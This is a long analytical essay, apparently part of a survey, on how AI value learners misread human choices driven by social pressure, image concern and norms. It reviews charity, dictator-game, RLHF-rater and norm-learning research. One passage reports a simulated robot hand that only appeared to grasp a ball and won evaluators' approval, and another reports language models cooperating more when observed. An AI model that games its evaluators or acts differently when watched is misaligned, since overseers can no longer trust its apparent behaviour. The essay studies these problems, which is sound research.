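A charity collector at the door puts people under much the same pressure as a dictator game, but with their own money at stake. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to thousands of homes near Chicago. Some households got no warning, some got a flyer on the door the day before with the time of the visit, and others got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want a visit.

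A flyer announcing a collector's visit should lead people who enjoy giving to be at home, and people who give because they find it hard to say no to avoid the collector. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25%. When it included a box to tick to decline the visit, giving fell by 28 to 42%, and most of the decrease was in gifts of less than $10. So a substantial share of the small gifts seem to have come from people who would have preferred not to be asked, like the woman who gives a collector $5 to avoid seeming stingy. People who gave larger sums mostly kept giving.

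DellaVigna and colleagues used these responses to estimate that turning a collector down in person costs someone the equivalent of $3.80 for a local charity and $1.40 for one in another state. These estimates cover social pressure as a whole. A householder might dread the collector's low opinion of her or feel bad about disappointing someone in person, and she can avoid both by staying out of sight. The experiment therefore shows that many people give for reasons other than the charity's income, but it doesn't show that image is the main reason.

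Butera, Metcalfe, Morrison and Taubinsky (2022) come closer to measuring concern for image by itself in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*. They asked members of a YMCA gym in North Carolina how much they would pay to have their attendance made public, or to keep it private, for each number of visits they might make in the coming month. Eight visits involve the same exercise and bring everyone the same benefits whether they are public or private, so the price a member names for eight visits is the value she places on other people knowing about them.

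That price depended heavily on how often she went. People would pay for recognition if they went often and pay to avoid it if they went rarely. Butera and colleagues found the same pattern of pride and shame in further experiments on raising money for charity. Publicity also raised gym attendance by roughly 17%. A value learner that observed only this increase might conclude that all the members liked the publicity, when some of them would have paid to escape it.

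### How much being watched changes

Not every audience has such a strong effect. Andreoni and Bernheim mention a study by Koch and Normann in which what the receiver might conclude about the dictator made little difference, apparently because the two were so far removed from each other. Complete privacy did not clearly reduce giving in Winking's online experiment, and dictators still gave when Ellingsen and colleagues hid them behind a screen.

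Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson's *Does observability affect prosociality?* (2018) is a meta-analysis of 134 effects from 117 papers. They found that people behave more generously when others can observe them, but the average correlation was only 0.14, so being observed accounts for about 2% of the variation in generosity. The effect was larger in laboratories than in the field or online, and larger when somebody was actually watching than when participants only felt watched.

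An average this small is compatible with large effects in some settings. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators knew that everyone in the room would find out what their partners had received, whereas Winking's were dividing a dollar with strangers they would never meet. Image models predict such differences because the weight on image should depend on who is watching and how much their opinion matters. But this also makes the models harder to refute, since a weak effect can always be explained by saying that the chooser didn't care about that audience. The hidden-chance experiment is more convincing than a comparison of public and private giving because the model also predicted how much the selfish dictators would give.

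## The case for learning norms instead of preferences

Guilt aversion and image concern both explain a gift by what the giver gets from it, such as relief or a better reputation. But people may also share money with a stranger because they think they ought to. On this view, much social behaviour follows rules about what is appropriate, and a learner should try to infer those rules instead of looking for a preference behind every choice.

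### Sympathy and commitment

Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". If you try to stop torture because the thought of it makes you ill, you act from sympathy. You act from commitment if the thought doesn't make you feel any worse, but you believe torture is wrong and are ready to act against it. Someone acting from commitment may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another she could have chosen, even counting her feelings about other people.

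Suppose two people in a dictator game each give away half of their $10. The first enjoys the receiver's good luck and is happier than if she had kept everything. The second would have been happier with the full $10 but thinks one should share a windfall. The same utility function can describe both choices, but higher utility means greater well-being only for the first person. Sen concluded that commitment, which motivates the second person, breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them. Value learners usually rely on that link.

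Commitment can explain gifts that nobody will ever hear about, which guilt aversion and concern for other people's opinions can't. But it doesn't explain which rules people follow, or why they follow them only some of the time. In *The Grammar of Society* (2005), Cristina Bicchieri proposes that people follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and think enough others believe they ought to. She calls these empirical and normative expectations. Someone may wait her turn at a ferry while everyone else does, then push ahead once the queue collapses. An observer who saw only the pushing would conclude that she doesn't care about fairness, though she has followed the same conditional rule throughout.

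What people expect others to do can conflict with what they expect others to approve of. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of the experiments, reports that people then tend to do what others do. In a well-known field experiment, for instance, people littered more where there was already litter.

In the working paper *I Didn't Know Either*, Hua (2025) tested this kind of conditional behaviour in the game where dictators can avoid learning how their choice affects the receiver. Hua told some dictators that 10%, 30% or 70% of earlier participants had chosen not to look. Dictators were more likely to look if they heard that most others had, and the effect was strongest among those who had expected many others not to look. The receivers would never know who had looked, so concern for their opinion can't explain the difference. Self-image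 might explain it, because not looking reflects worse on one's character when nearly everyone looks.

### Measuring what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured norms separately from behaviour to avoid inventing a norm that fit what people had done. They asked 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to read about a dictator game and rate every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A rater earned an extra $5 or $10 if her rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common one in her session. This gave her a reason to report what she thought people generally considered appropriate, even if she disagreed.

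The raters saw one of two games with the same 11 final divisions. In the standard game the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" game each player starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, and these are some of the averages:

| Dictator's and receiver's payoffs | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
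|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Do nothing | 0.93 |

People judge taking money to be less appropriate than failing to give it, even when everyone ends up with the same amount. The difference is largest for divisions between an equal split and the dictator having everything. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that dictators in the bully game would avoid those divisions, with more of them splitting equally and more of the rest taking everything.

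They tested this with 106 other students, who moved dollar bills between envelopes in a hallway so that nobody could see what they did. To analyse the choices, they gave each action the utility

u(a) = β · π(a) + γ · N(a)

where π(a) is the dictator's payoff, N(a) is the average rating, and β and γ are the weights on money and on appropriateness. They estimated the weights with the softmax choice rule, and got 0.656 for β and 1.858 for γ. The ratio 2γ/β then gives the price of moving from the bottom of the rating scale to the top, which is $5.66. Putting these weights back into the rule gives the predictions below.

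| Dictator's choice | Standard, actual | Standard, predicted | Bully, actual | Bully, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $10 | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| Keeps $6 to $9 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| Splits equally | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Keeps less than half | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

An outcome-only model must predict the same percentages in both games. The model with ratings correctly predicts the direction of the change but less than half of its size, even though Krupka and Weber fitted the weights to the same choices. The evidence for their second prediction is also weaker than they suggest. Of the dictators who left the receiver with less than half, 40% kept everything in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. They report a p-value of 0.03 from a regression that controls for class size and groups the students by session, but a plain comparison of the two percentages gives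 about 0.33.

Capraro and colleagues add that several other experiments found no effect of letting dictators take instead of give. Comparing average gifts could miss the effect, though, because the ratings predict more extreme choices rather than a different average.

The ratings do better on games that other researchers had already run. Raters gave −0.07 to quietly leaving the game with $10 and −0.82 to choosing to play and keeping it all. With the weights above, that difference is worth about $2, so paying a dollar to leave makes sense. The softmax rule predicts that 32% of dictators would leave with $9, and 33% did in the two original studies. Some of the match must be luck, since the raters judged a free exit and the original dictators had already divided the money. The ratings also help explain why people give less when they could have taken money instead. In List's game, keeping everything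 scored −0.75 when taking was impossible and −0.26 when the dictator could have taken a dollar.

But the same weights don't fit every experiment. In List's experiment, where dictators had $5 to divide instead of $10, they would give up only $2.67 to move from the bottom of the scale to the top. Krupka and Weber expect that much larger sums would also need different weights.

The raters seem to have judged what people ought to do rather than guessed what people do, since 83% called an equal split very appropriate but only 15% of the dictators chose it. Raters also don't seem to skew their ratings in their own favour. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) collected ratings from dictators, receivers and uninvolved people and found no important differences between the groups.

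The ratings can't show why an action is appropriate. Raters may have objected less to a quiet exit because it disappoints nobody, in which case the norm already includes the receiver's expectations. Capraro and colleagues describe a task by Kimbrough and Vostroknutov that gives clearer evidence that people follow rules for their own sake. Participants walk a figure across a screen past five red lights and lose money for every second they wait. Waiting helps nobody, but those who waited longer also gave more in dictator games.

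### When only the words change

Krupka and Weber's two games differed in who held the money at the start. Other experiments change only the names of the actions. In one that Capraro and colleagues review, people chose between an equal division among three players and an unequal one with a larger total. More people chose the larger total when it was called "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was called "more fair". In ultimatum games, responders turned down more offers when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff".

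Some of these effects have a simpler explanation. People cooperate more in a game called the "community game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street game", but the name may only change what they expect the other player to do. Such expectations can't explain the three-player result, because the other two players had no decision to make. People also seem to know that wording matters. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment in which receivers could pick the instructions dictators would read, and a significant proportion picked wording likely to earn them more.

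Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, in *Language-based Games*, present a formal framework in which utility can depend on descriptions. They fix a language, meaning a set of statements that might be true of a game, and define a situation as a complete and consistent list of the true ones. Players assign utility to situations, so a player can prefer one state of the world to another only if her language can express the difference.

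In the main example, Bob wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. The statements "Bob proposes" and "Alice expects him to" can each be true or false, which gives four situations. Bob gets 1 if he proposes when Alice doesn't expect it or doesn't propose when she does, and 0 otherwise. If the language used to describe situations covers only what players do, the result is ordinary game theory. If it also covers their beliefs, expressed as probabilities, the result is a psychological game. A coarser language can explain other habits. For example, a shopper whose language contains only "under $4" and "$4 or more" will ignore the difference between $3.98 and $3.99 but not the one between $3.99 and $4.00.

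Coarse languages make behaviour harder to predict. Suppose Alice normally gains by cheating her partner, but if Bob is sure she will cheat, she resents it so much that she would rather cooperate. Bob is then wrong to be sure, but if he has any doubt, she cheats. The woman who repaid kindness in an earlier example could settle on taking three times out of four, but randomizing doesn't help here because any doubt counts as "not sure". Bjorndahl and colleagues show that such a game may have no equilibrium, even if players choose at random.

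The framework can also redescribe outcomes without explaining them, since an analyst can add whatever statement fits the latest result. Capraro and colleagues argue that economics is shifting towards language-based preferences, but acknowledge that they know of no study measuring how much behaviour such models explain.

It is hard for a value learner to tell whether a person's response to wording reflects a value or a mistake. If the word "fair" changes someone's choice, it may have reminded her of a rule she accepts, or it may have manipulated her. Capraro and colleagues favour the first explanation because in several experiments the wording changed what people judged to be right as well as what they did, although manipulation could also change both.

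### Norms as the target of alignment

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems in general. The usual approach, which they call "preferentist", models people as roughly maximising a utility function and has AI systems maximise that function, or some combination of many people's functions.

The first objection to learning preferences is that a preference contains too little information. It ranks one option above another without giving the reason, and without the reason a system can't predict how the ranking extends to new options. People form their preferences from values such as honesty, health or beauty, and sometimes those values don't produce a ranking. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may be unable to say which is better, yet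 may not consider them equally good. A utility function has to rank one above the other or give them equal value.

They also point out that the usual reward functions, which score each moment separately, can't easily express a wish to keep a promise. Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier, which Vanberg varied by switching players' partners. Designers can add the promise to the recorded state, but only if they think of it.

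Another objection is that current systems learn from judgements that don't show what people want overall. Companies train chatbots partly by having people compare answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These people typically judge how well an answer follows the instructions, which is a judgement by a particular standard, like calling something a good knife. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward from such judgements is acceptable for limited tasks like planning a trip, where people readily trade comfort against time. They doubt it will work for an assistant that helps someone for years, during which her preferences will change and sometimes conflict.

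One proposal is to align each system with the normative standards of its social role rather than with people's preferences, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A maths student, for example, may prefer to get the answers and may choose them every time, but a good tutor sometimes withholds them. The tutor can follow that standard without working out everything the student wants. Different systems would follow different standards, so no single ranking of outcomes would have to represent all of humanity.

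Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer this as a research agenda and say they don't aim to give a decisive argument. Their objections to simple reward functions are stronger than their case that norms will work better, because agreed standards also need interpreting in new situations, and the values behind them can conflict too.

### Norms inside a utility function

An economist can accept most of this and still keep the utility function. Krupka and Weber did, by adding a term for appropriateness. Other models in Capraro and colleagues' review use a person's own moral standards instead, and one by Bašić and Verrina uses both:

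u(a) = v(π(a)) + γ · S(a) + δ · P(a)

S(a) is how much society approves of action a, P(a) is how right the person herself thinks it is, and γ and δ are the weights she puts on each. So a utility function can represent norm-following, at least for choices like these, contrary to the claim that none can. Such a function depends on actions as well as payoffs, but functions of this kind are no longer unusual.

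A more serious question is how a system should use the function once it has learned it. With Krupka and Weber's weights, an equal split rated 0.87 is worth about $2.50 more to a dictator than the same $5 from an action rated zero. A system that maximised her utility across situations might therefore seek out occasions for her to share. But if she shares because she feels obliged to, she may not want more obligations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a system has a reason to steer its user towards the contexts where it earns more reward. The function only compares actions within one game, so a designer could avoid the problem by using it only for that. This would treat the norm as a limit on how to act rather than as a good to produce, which is close to what both Sen and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want.

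### Bad norms and broken ones

Norms can be unjust. Akerlof and Kranton developed a model, included in Capraro and colleagues' review, partly to study gender discrimination at work. In the model, people's utility depends on how their society thinks someone of their sex or class should behave. A system that learned and upheld these norms would help keep women out of jobs that people considered unsuitable for them. Krupka and Weber's method wouldn't reveal the injustice, because its ratings measure only what people think others approve of.

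Norms also conflict with each other and with people's own principles. Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan who must choose between a $5 steak and a $10 vegan meal. She may pay double to avoid the steak even if she knows that most people see nothing wrong with it. An assistant would order her the right meal if it followed her preferences, but the wrong one if it followed the social norm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want standards people would agree to, and that people might not agree to existing customs. This deals with much of the injustice, since women would be unlikely to agree to a rule that excluded them. But what people will agree to depends on what they want and what they stand to lose. Negotiating a standard, or working out what people would have negotiated, requires knowing a good deal about their preferences. So preferences still matter, even though they are no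 longer the system's direct target.

### Learning a norm from people who break it

Norms may be even harder to infer from behaviour than preferences are, because people often break them. In Krupka and Weber's standard dictator game, 16 dictators kept everything and 8 split equally. Raters considered keeping everything the worst available action and splitting equally the best, so a learner that assumed common behaviour was approved would rank the two in the wrong order.

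Asking people is an obvious alternative, and the rating method shows that it can work. A practical advantage is that the answers can come from people other than the one whose choices the learner is trying to explain. But the researchers had to describe each game and list every action before anyone could rate the actions, and the ratings apply only to the population that gave them. Krupka and Weber mention later work in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when they had to match Americans' ratings than when they had to match those of people from home.

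Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about people's values. They suggest drawing on language models, which were trained on a lot of text in which people call actions rude, generous or dishonest. They would build this knowledge into a more structured model of how people decide, because they don't trust language models to reason reliably about values on their own. Such a learner would start with a better list of possible motives than one given only payoffs. It would still have to infer whether a dictator gave $5 because she accepted the norm or because she thought the receiver would condemn her for breaking it.

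## How far an outcome-only learner goes wrong

A learner that considers only payoffs will misread some choices. These mistakes may not matter if they are small or don't affect what the learner does. A worked example suggests how large they can be. A woman in the standard dictator game can give a stranger either $5 of her $10 or nothing, and she gives $5. The experimenter then offers her $9 to leave before the stranger hears of the game, and she takes it.

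### A gift followed by an exit

The learner considers three types of people and starts out thinking each equally likely. A selfish person cares only about her own money. An inequity-averse person has Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, with a weight of 0.7 on being ahead. An appearance-concerned person has the function that Dana and colleagues proposed, with a weight of 1.5 on departing from what the receiver expects. She thinks he expects $5 if she stays and nothing if she leaves. (The label is loose, since it covers both guilt and concern for image.) Their utilities, in dollars, are:

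| Option | Selfish | Inequity-averse | Appearance-concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and give nothing | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Stay and give $5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave with $9 | 9 | 2.7 | 9 |

The learner uses the softmax rule with a temperature of $1. For two options, the rule reduces to 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the utility of the chosen option minus the utility of the other. The three types therefore give $5 with these probabilities:

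Selfish: 1/(1 + e^5) = 0.007
Inequity-averse: 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.881
Appearance-concerned: 1/(1 + e^−2.5) = 0.924

Because the types started out equally likely, the learner only has to divide each probability by their sum, 1.812. After the gift, it assigns 0.4% to selfish, 49% to inequity-averse and 51% to appearance-concerned. The gift almost rules out selfishness but hardly helps the learner tell the other two types apart.

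The woman then chooses between $9 outside the game and an equal split inside it. Leaving is worth $4 more than staying to a selfish or appearance-concerned person and $2.30 less to an inequity-averse one. The learner works out how likely each type was to leave, multiplies by the probability of the gift, and rescales again:

| | Selfish | Inequity-averse | Appearance-concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of giving $5 | 0.007 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
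| Probability of then leaving | 0.982 | 0.091 | 0.982 |
| Probability of doing both | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.908 |
| Belief after the exit | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Belief if the third type is missing | 8% | 92% | – |

The last row shows what happens if the designers leave out the appearance-concerned type. For this outcome-only learner, the probability that the woman is inequity-averse is 99% after the gift and still 92% after the exit. Neither of the two remaining types would make both choices without a mistake. A selfish person would give $5 by mistake less than 1% of the time, while an inequity-averse person would leave by mistake 9% of the time. The learner therefore still favors inequity aversion and treats the exit as a mistake.

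The 91% in the table is probably too high, because Dana and colleagues' formula predicts more exits among givers than they observed. The outcome-only learner doesn't use that formula, so the 92% is unaffected.

More data of the same kind makes the outcome-only learner more confident. Each time the woman gives $5 and leaves, the odds of inequity aversion against selfishness rise by a factor of 12, so after three rounds the learner is more than 99.9% sure that she is inequity-averse. Yet the chance that an inequity-averse person would leave all three times is less than one in a thousand. Bayes' rule doesn't detect this poor fit, because it only compares the candidates with each other.

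Letting the learner estimate the temperature as well would not help here. For both of its candidates, an infinite temperature best fits a gift followed by an exit, so the learner would conclude that she chooses at random.

### Acting on the wrong answer

Suppose an assistant now divides another $10 for her in private, so that the receiver never learns that anyone divided it. An assistant with the outcome-only learner's beliefs compares:

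Keep everything: 0.924 × 3 + 0.076 × 10 = 3.5
Give $5: 5

It gives $5. If she is appearance-concerned, she would have kept it all, since he expects nothing. The assistant has cost her $5.

An assistant that considered all three types would keep the money. It would do so even before seeing her leave, when it thought inequity aversion and concern for appearances about equally likely. Keeping everything would lower her utility by only $2 (from 5 to 3) if she is inequity-averse, while giving the money away would lower it by $5 if she is one of the other two types. So the assistant should give only if it is more than 71% sure that she is inequity-averse. The outcome-only learner is well above that threshold when the temperature is $1 and barely above it, at 72%, when the temperature is $2.

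The learner can also make the opposite mistake. If it had observed her keeping $10 in private, it would assign an 89% probability to her being selfish. An assistant acting on that estimate would also keep everything in public, where she would rather give half.

With real people, the size of the error varies widely. A learner that inferred a taste for giving from the gifts in Lazear and colleagues' Barcelona game would have predicted three times as much sharing as there was once people could leave for free. But in Winking's online game, complete privacy made no clear difference, so the same kind of learner would have done fairly well.

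Researchers already train value learners on kind acts. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) describes a system that used inverse reinforcement learning on people's play in an online cooking game, where players could use some of their limited time to pass onions to another chef. If some players helped because they thought the other chef would notice, the learner would have to represent that motive to predict how they would help when no one was watching.

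### Looking good and being fooled

Appearances can also mislead a learner when nobody is trying to look good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses evaluators who misjudge what an AI system has done. In an early experiment it describes, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved.

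In this model, a rater cares about certain features of the system's behaviour. The true value of the behaviour depends on which features it has, while her rating depends on which features she believes it has. Suppose she cares only about grasping and values it at 1. Hovering in front of the ball is then worth 0, but she rates it 1 if she thinks she sees a grasp. A learner that treats her rating as the true value will reward hovering, while one that knows what she believed can work out that she values grasping. Even then, the learner may be unable to tell which features she values if her beliefs don't vary enough. For example, if she always thinks she sees a grasp and a lift together, the learner can't tell from her ratings which of the two she likes.

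The evaluator would change her rating if she saw the hand from the side. The woman who takes $9 to leave is not making a mistake of this kind. A learner has to account for what the evaluator thinks the robot did, but to interpret the woman's choice it has to account for what she thinks the receiver will expect or conclude. Lang and Forré's model covers only the evaluator's case, because its features describe the AI system's behaviour and not the rater's reputation.

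Ratings can also depend on what people expect the system to do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, but both drove legally. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched nothing.

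Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from people who had watched nothing. The analysis excludes 121 of the 259 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and uses only the answers that the remaining 138 gave with extreme confidence.

In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues also measured how much a rater's wrong belief about an agent could lower the agent's score. They trained the agent to cross a grid with a cliff, using ratings from a simulated rater. When the agent was perfectly reliable and the rater knew it, the agent scored 7.9 on average. When the rater thought the agent would move at random 30% of the time, the score fell to 1.7. Correct beliefs usually produced the best agent, but not always.

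Raters' beliefs can affect their choices even if they care only about outcomes. For example, someone who thinks the car is likely to crash has a good reason to prefer the slow one. So the experiment shows that a learner needs to account for what raters believe, but not that their utility depends on those beliefs.

### When people know that a machine is learning

People who know that a system is learning from them may choose their actions to teach it, which makes the system itself an audience. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person and a robot cooking together when only the person knows the recipe. In one case, she wants soup but the robot's initial guess is salad, so she waits for a turn instead of adding spinach.

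If the robot assumes the person acts as if it already knew the recipe, it fails to understand why she waited, and the meal goes wrong. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she doesn't want salad, because she would have added the spinach if she did. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the robot assumes about her.

In a larger test with four recipes, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the person taught and the robot expected it, but only 46% of the time when neither was true. This gap overstates how much the robot's wrong assumption hurts performance, because the person also stopped teaching in the second case. The simulated people followed a softmax rule, as the robot assumed, but real people might not.

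Real people seem to change their behaviour when they know they are training a machine. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10 in the ultimatum game. About half knew their answers would train an AI system they would meet in a later session. This group refused offers of $3 or less more often than the other participants did (p = 0.01), but did not refuse higher offers more often. An outcome-only learner trained on their choices would therefore overestimate how much they usually mind getting less than the other player.

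However, participants received only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round out of 24, so turning down $3 cost them less than a cent on average. Only the people training the system saw a picture of a webcam beside each offer, so they may have refused because they felt watched as well as because they wanted to teach. In a second experiment, people also refused unfair offers more often when only others would face the system, so they weren't acting purely out of self-interest.

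Two later papers make a selfish explanation even less likely. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained the system kept refusing unfair offers in a later session, even though they knew they were no longer training it. Treiman and colleagues think they had formed a habit. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained a system that would later respond to their own proposals. They could gain by accepting low offers, both immediately and later when the system accepted low offers from them, but they still refused unfair ones. They may have been following a fairness norm or trying to look fair, and the experiments don't separate the two.

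### Raters who have an audience

Chatbot companies use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. The raters are often paid workers whose employers may check their ratings, so they could have reasons to look fair-minded, polite or conscientious. But a search found no study that directly tests whether raters' concern for their image distorts reward-model data.

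*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several biases that could affect raters, including tendencies to agree and to see themselves favourably. It suggests either avoiding situations where a bias is extreme or correcting for it with a model of how people behave.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many raters' judgements in the same direction, in which case collecting more ratings wouldn't average the bias away. They propose ways to test this hypothesis but have no data yet.

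The same argument would apply to image. Suppose raters privately value a frank answer one unit more than a pious one. With a temperature of one, they choose the frank answer 73% of the time. If a supervisor reads their ratings, the wish to look good adds two units to the value of the pious answer, so they choose the frank one only 27% of the time. If supervisors read half of the ratings, raters choose each answer half the time overall, and the reward model learns that they value the two equally. A million more ratings collected in the same way would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

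Checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't reveal the problem if they all felt the same pressure. It could even make the problem worse, because a rater who loses work for disagreeing with the majority has a reason, like Krupka and Weber's raters, to report what she thinks others will choose.

### Public and private likes

Social platforms use likes to decide what to show people, so they also infer preferences from choices that others may see. In June 2024, X (formerly Twitter) stopped showing the public who had liked a post. If people had been holding back for fear of embarrassment, likes for controversial accounts should have risen.

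In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compared likes before and after likers' identities were hidden, using data on 153,704 posts and 324 million likes. They treated politicians, political influencers, extremists and OnlyFans creators as risky to like in public, and compared them with actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. Likes for the risky accounts rose by about 1% relative to the others, with a 95% interval from −2.3% to 4.4%.

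The result makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't establish the "true null effect" that Chuai and colleagues claim, because they consider a change of 1% large enough to matter and the interval includes changes several times that size. In a survey, 203 users rated their willingness to like posts on contentious topics 3 to 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when likes were private. That is roughly a tenth higher than for public likes, so if users had behaved as they said, likes should have risen by more than the upper end of the interval.

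The change might have had little effect even on people who care about their image, because people can still see who liked their own posts. Many users also may not have known about the change, since 46% of those surveyed first heard of it from the survey. Even so, the result is good evidence that a learner can sometimes ignore image without making large errors, at least when predicting behaviour across a whole platform.

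### Asking a machine to do it

Delegating to a machine can let people get a result without openly asking for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), participants reported die rolls either themselves or through a machine. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they gave the machine explicit rules and about 50% when they trained it by supervised learning. Even fewer were honest when they gave it a goal.

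Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more in the last two versions because they could more plausibly deny having meant to. A learner that watched people report their own rolls would conclude that almost everyone values honesty, and it would be badly wrong about the instructions they give to machines. The result doesn't show whether participants wanted to deny their intentions to the researchers or to themselves, or simply thought less carefully about what the machine would do.

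Delegation can make people behave better or worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports better behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could choose someone else to play a version of the dictator game for them. They tended to choose the agents who gave least, and donations fell even though no machine was involved.

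### Telling language models that others will see

Language models learn largely from human text, so they could pick up people's sensitivity to an audience without anyone writing it into a reward function. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told the models either that their choice was anonymous or that future opponents would see it.

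Making choices public raised the cooperation rate by 11.6 percentage points on average for three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate rose by only 3.9 points for two ordinary instruction-following models, and at some settings they cooperated more in private.

Jung and colleagues describe this as image concern, but a purely self-interested player would also cooperate more if future opponents could reward it for a good reputation. The effect was larger in the reasoning models, which often worked out expected payoffs before choosing, so strategy is a plausible explanation. All five models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters). Whatever the reason for the difference, someone who tested the reasoning models only in public would overestimate how often they cooperate in private, and an outcome-only learner makes the same mistake about people.

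### If visibility stays the same

In many simple cases, the error is harmless as long as the system's actions are as visible as the choices it learned from. If a woman gives $5 when the receiver will know, an assistant that gives $5 when the receiver will know is doing what she would do, whether she likes equality or fears his disapproval. This justifies using public choices to predict other public choices in such cases.

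But the reply doesn't cover the choice to leave. Suppose the assistant plays the public game for her and the experimenter offers it the same $9. Given its outcome-only beliefs, it values leaving at 0.924 × 2.7 + 0.076 × 9 = 3.2 and staying at 5, so it stays. She took the $9 herself in this situation, but the assistant treats that as a mistake and corrects it. It would refuse to leave for less than about $14, whereas she would leave for anything over $5. An assistant that copied her choices would take the $9. The reply therefore works better for systems that imitate people than for systems that infer what people want and then try to get them more of it.

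Visibility is also likely to change when a machine takes over. If the receiver knows that software chose the gift, he may infer less about her from it. People may also respond differently to a machine in other ways. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI system instead of a person. So an assistant that makes the same public choice she would may not get the same response.

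An assistant might also make many decisions that determine whether she faces an audience at all, such as accepting invitations, answering messages or arranging visits for her. If it had learned from her public gifts that she likes sharing, it would agree to a visit from every charity collector who asked, including those she would have stayed away from home to avoid.

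## Whether choices can tell the motives apart

An assistant that could tell whether someone gives because they like sharing or because they fear looking mean would know which charity collectors to let in. Its designers can add the fear to its list of candidate motives, but the assistant also needs data that favour one motive over the other. Whether choices provide such data depends on what the assistant assumes about how people choose, and on whether anything about the audience ever changes.

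### Behaviour without assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong prove their negative result for a learner that already knows what a person would do in every situation. Three absurd ways of splitting her behaviour into a reward function and a planner always work:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her habits anyway.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the largest immediate reward.
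- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the worst action.

Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably exclude the absurd ones. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that program plus a few lines, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.

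A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so choosing one explanation requires information beyond her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

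The learner would be in trouble even if the conjecture were false. Reversing every reward, and the planner's response to it, leaves her behaviour the same and makes the program only slightly longer, so simplicity can't tell a learner whether she wants money or wants to be rid of it. (The proofs assume a programming language in which such steps are short, which seems reasonable.)

The learner has to bring in from outside the data what Mindermann and Armstrong call normative assumptions. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The softmax rule is also a normative assumption, and it excludes the planner that always picks the worst action.

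### An unknown audience

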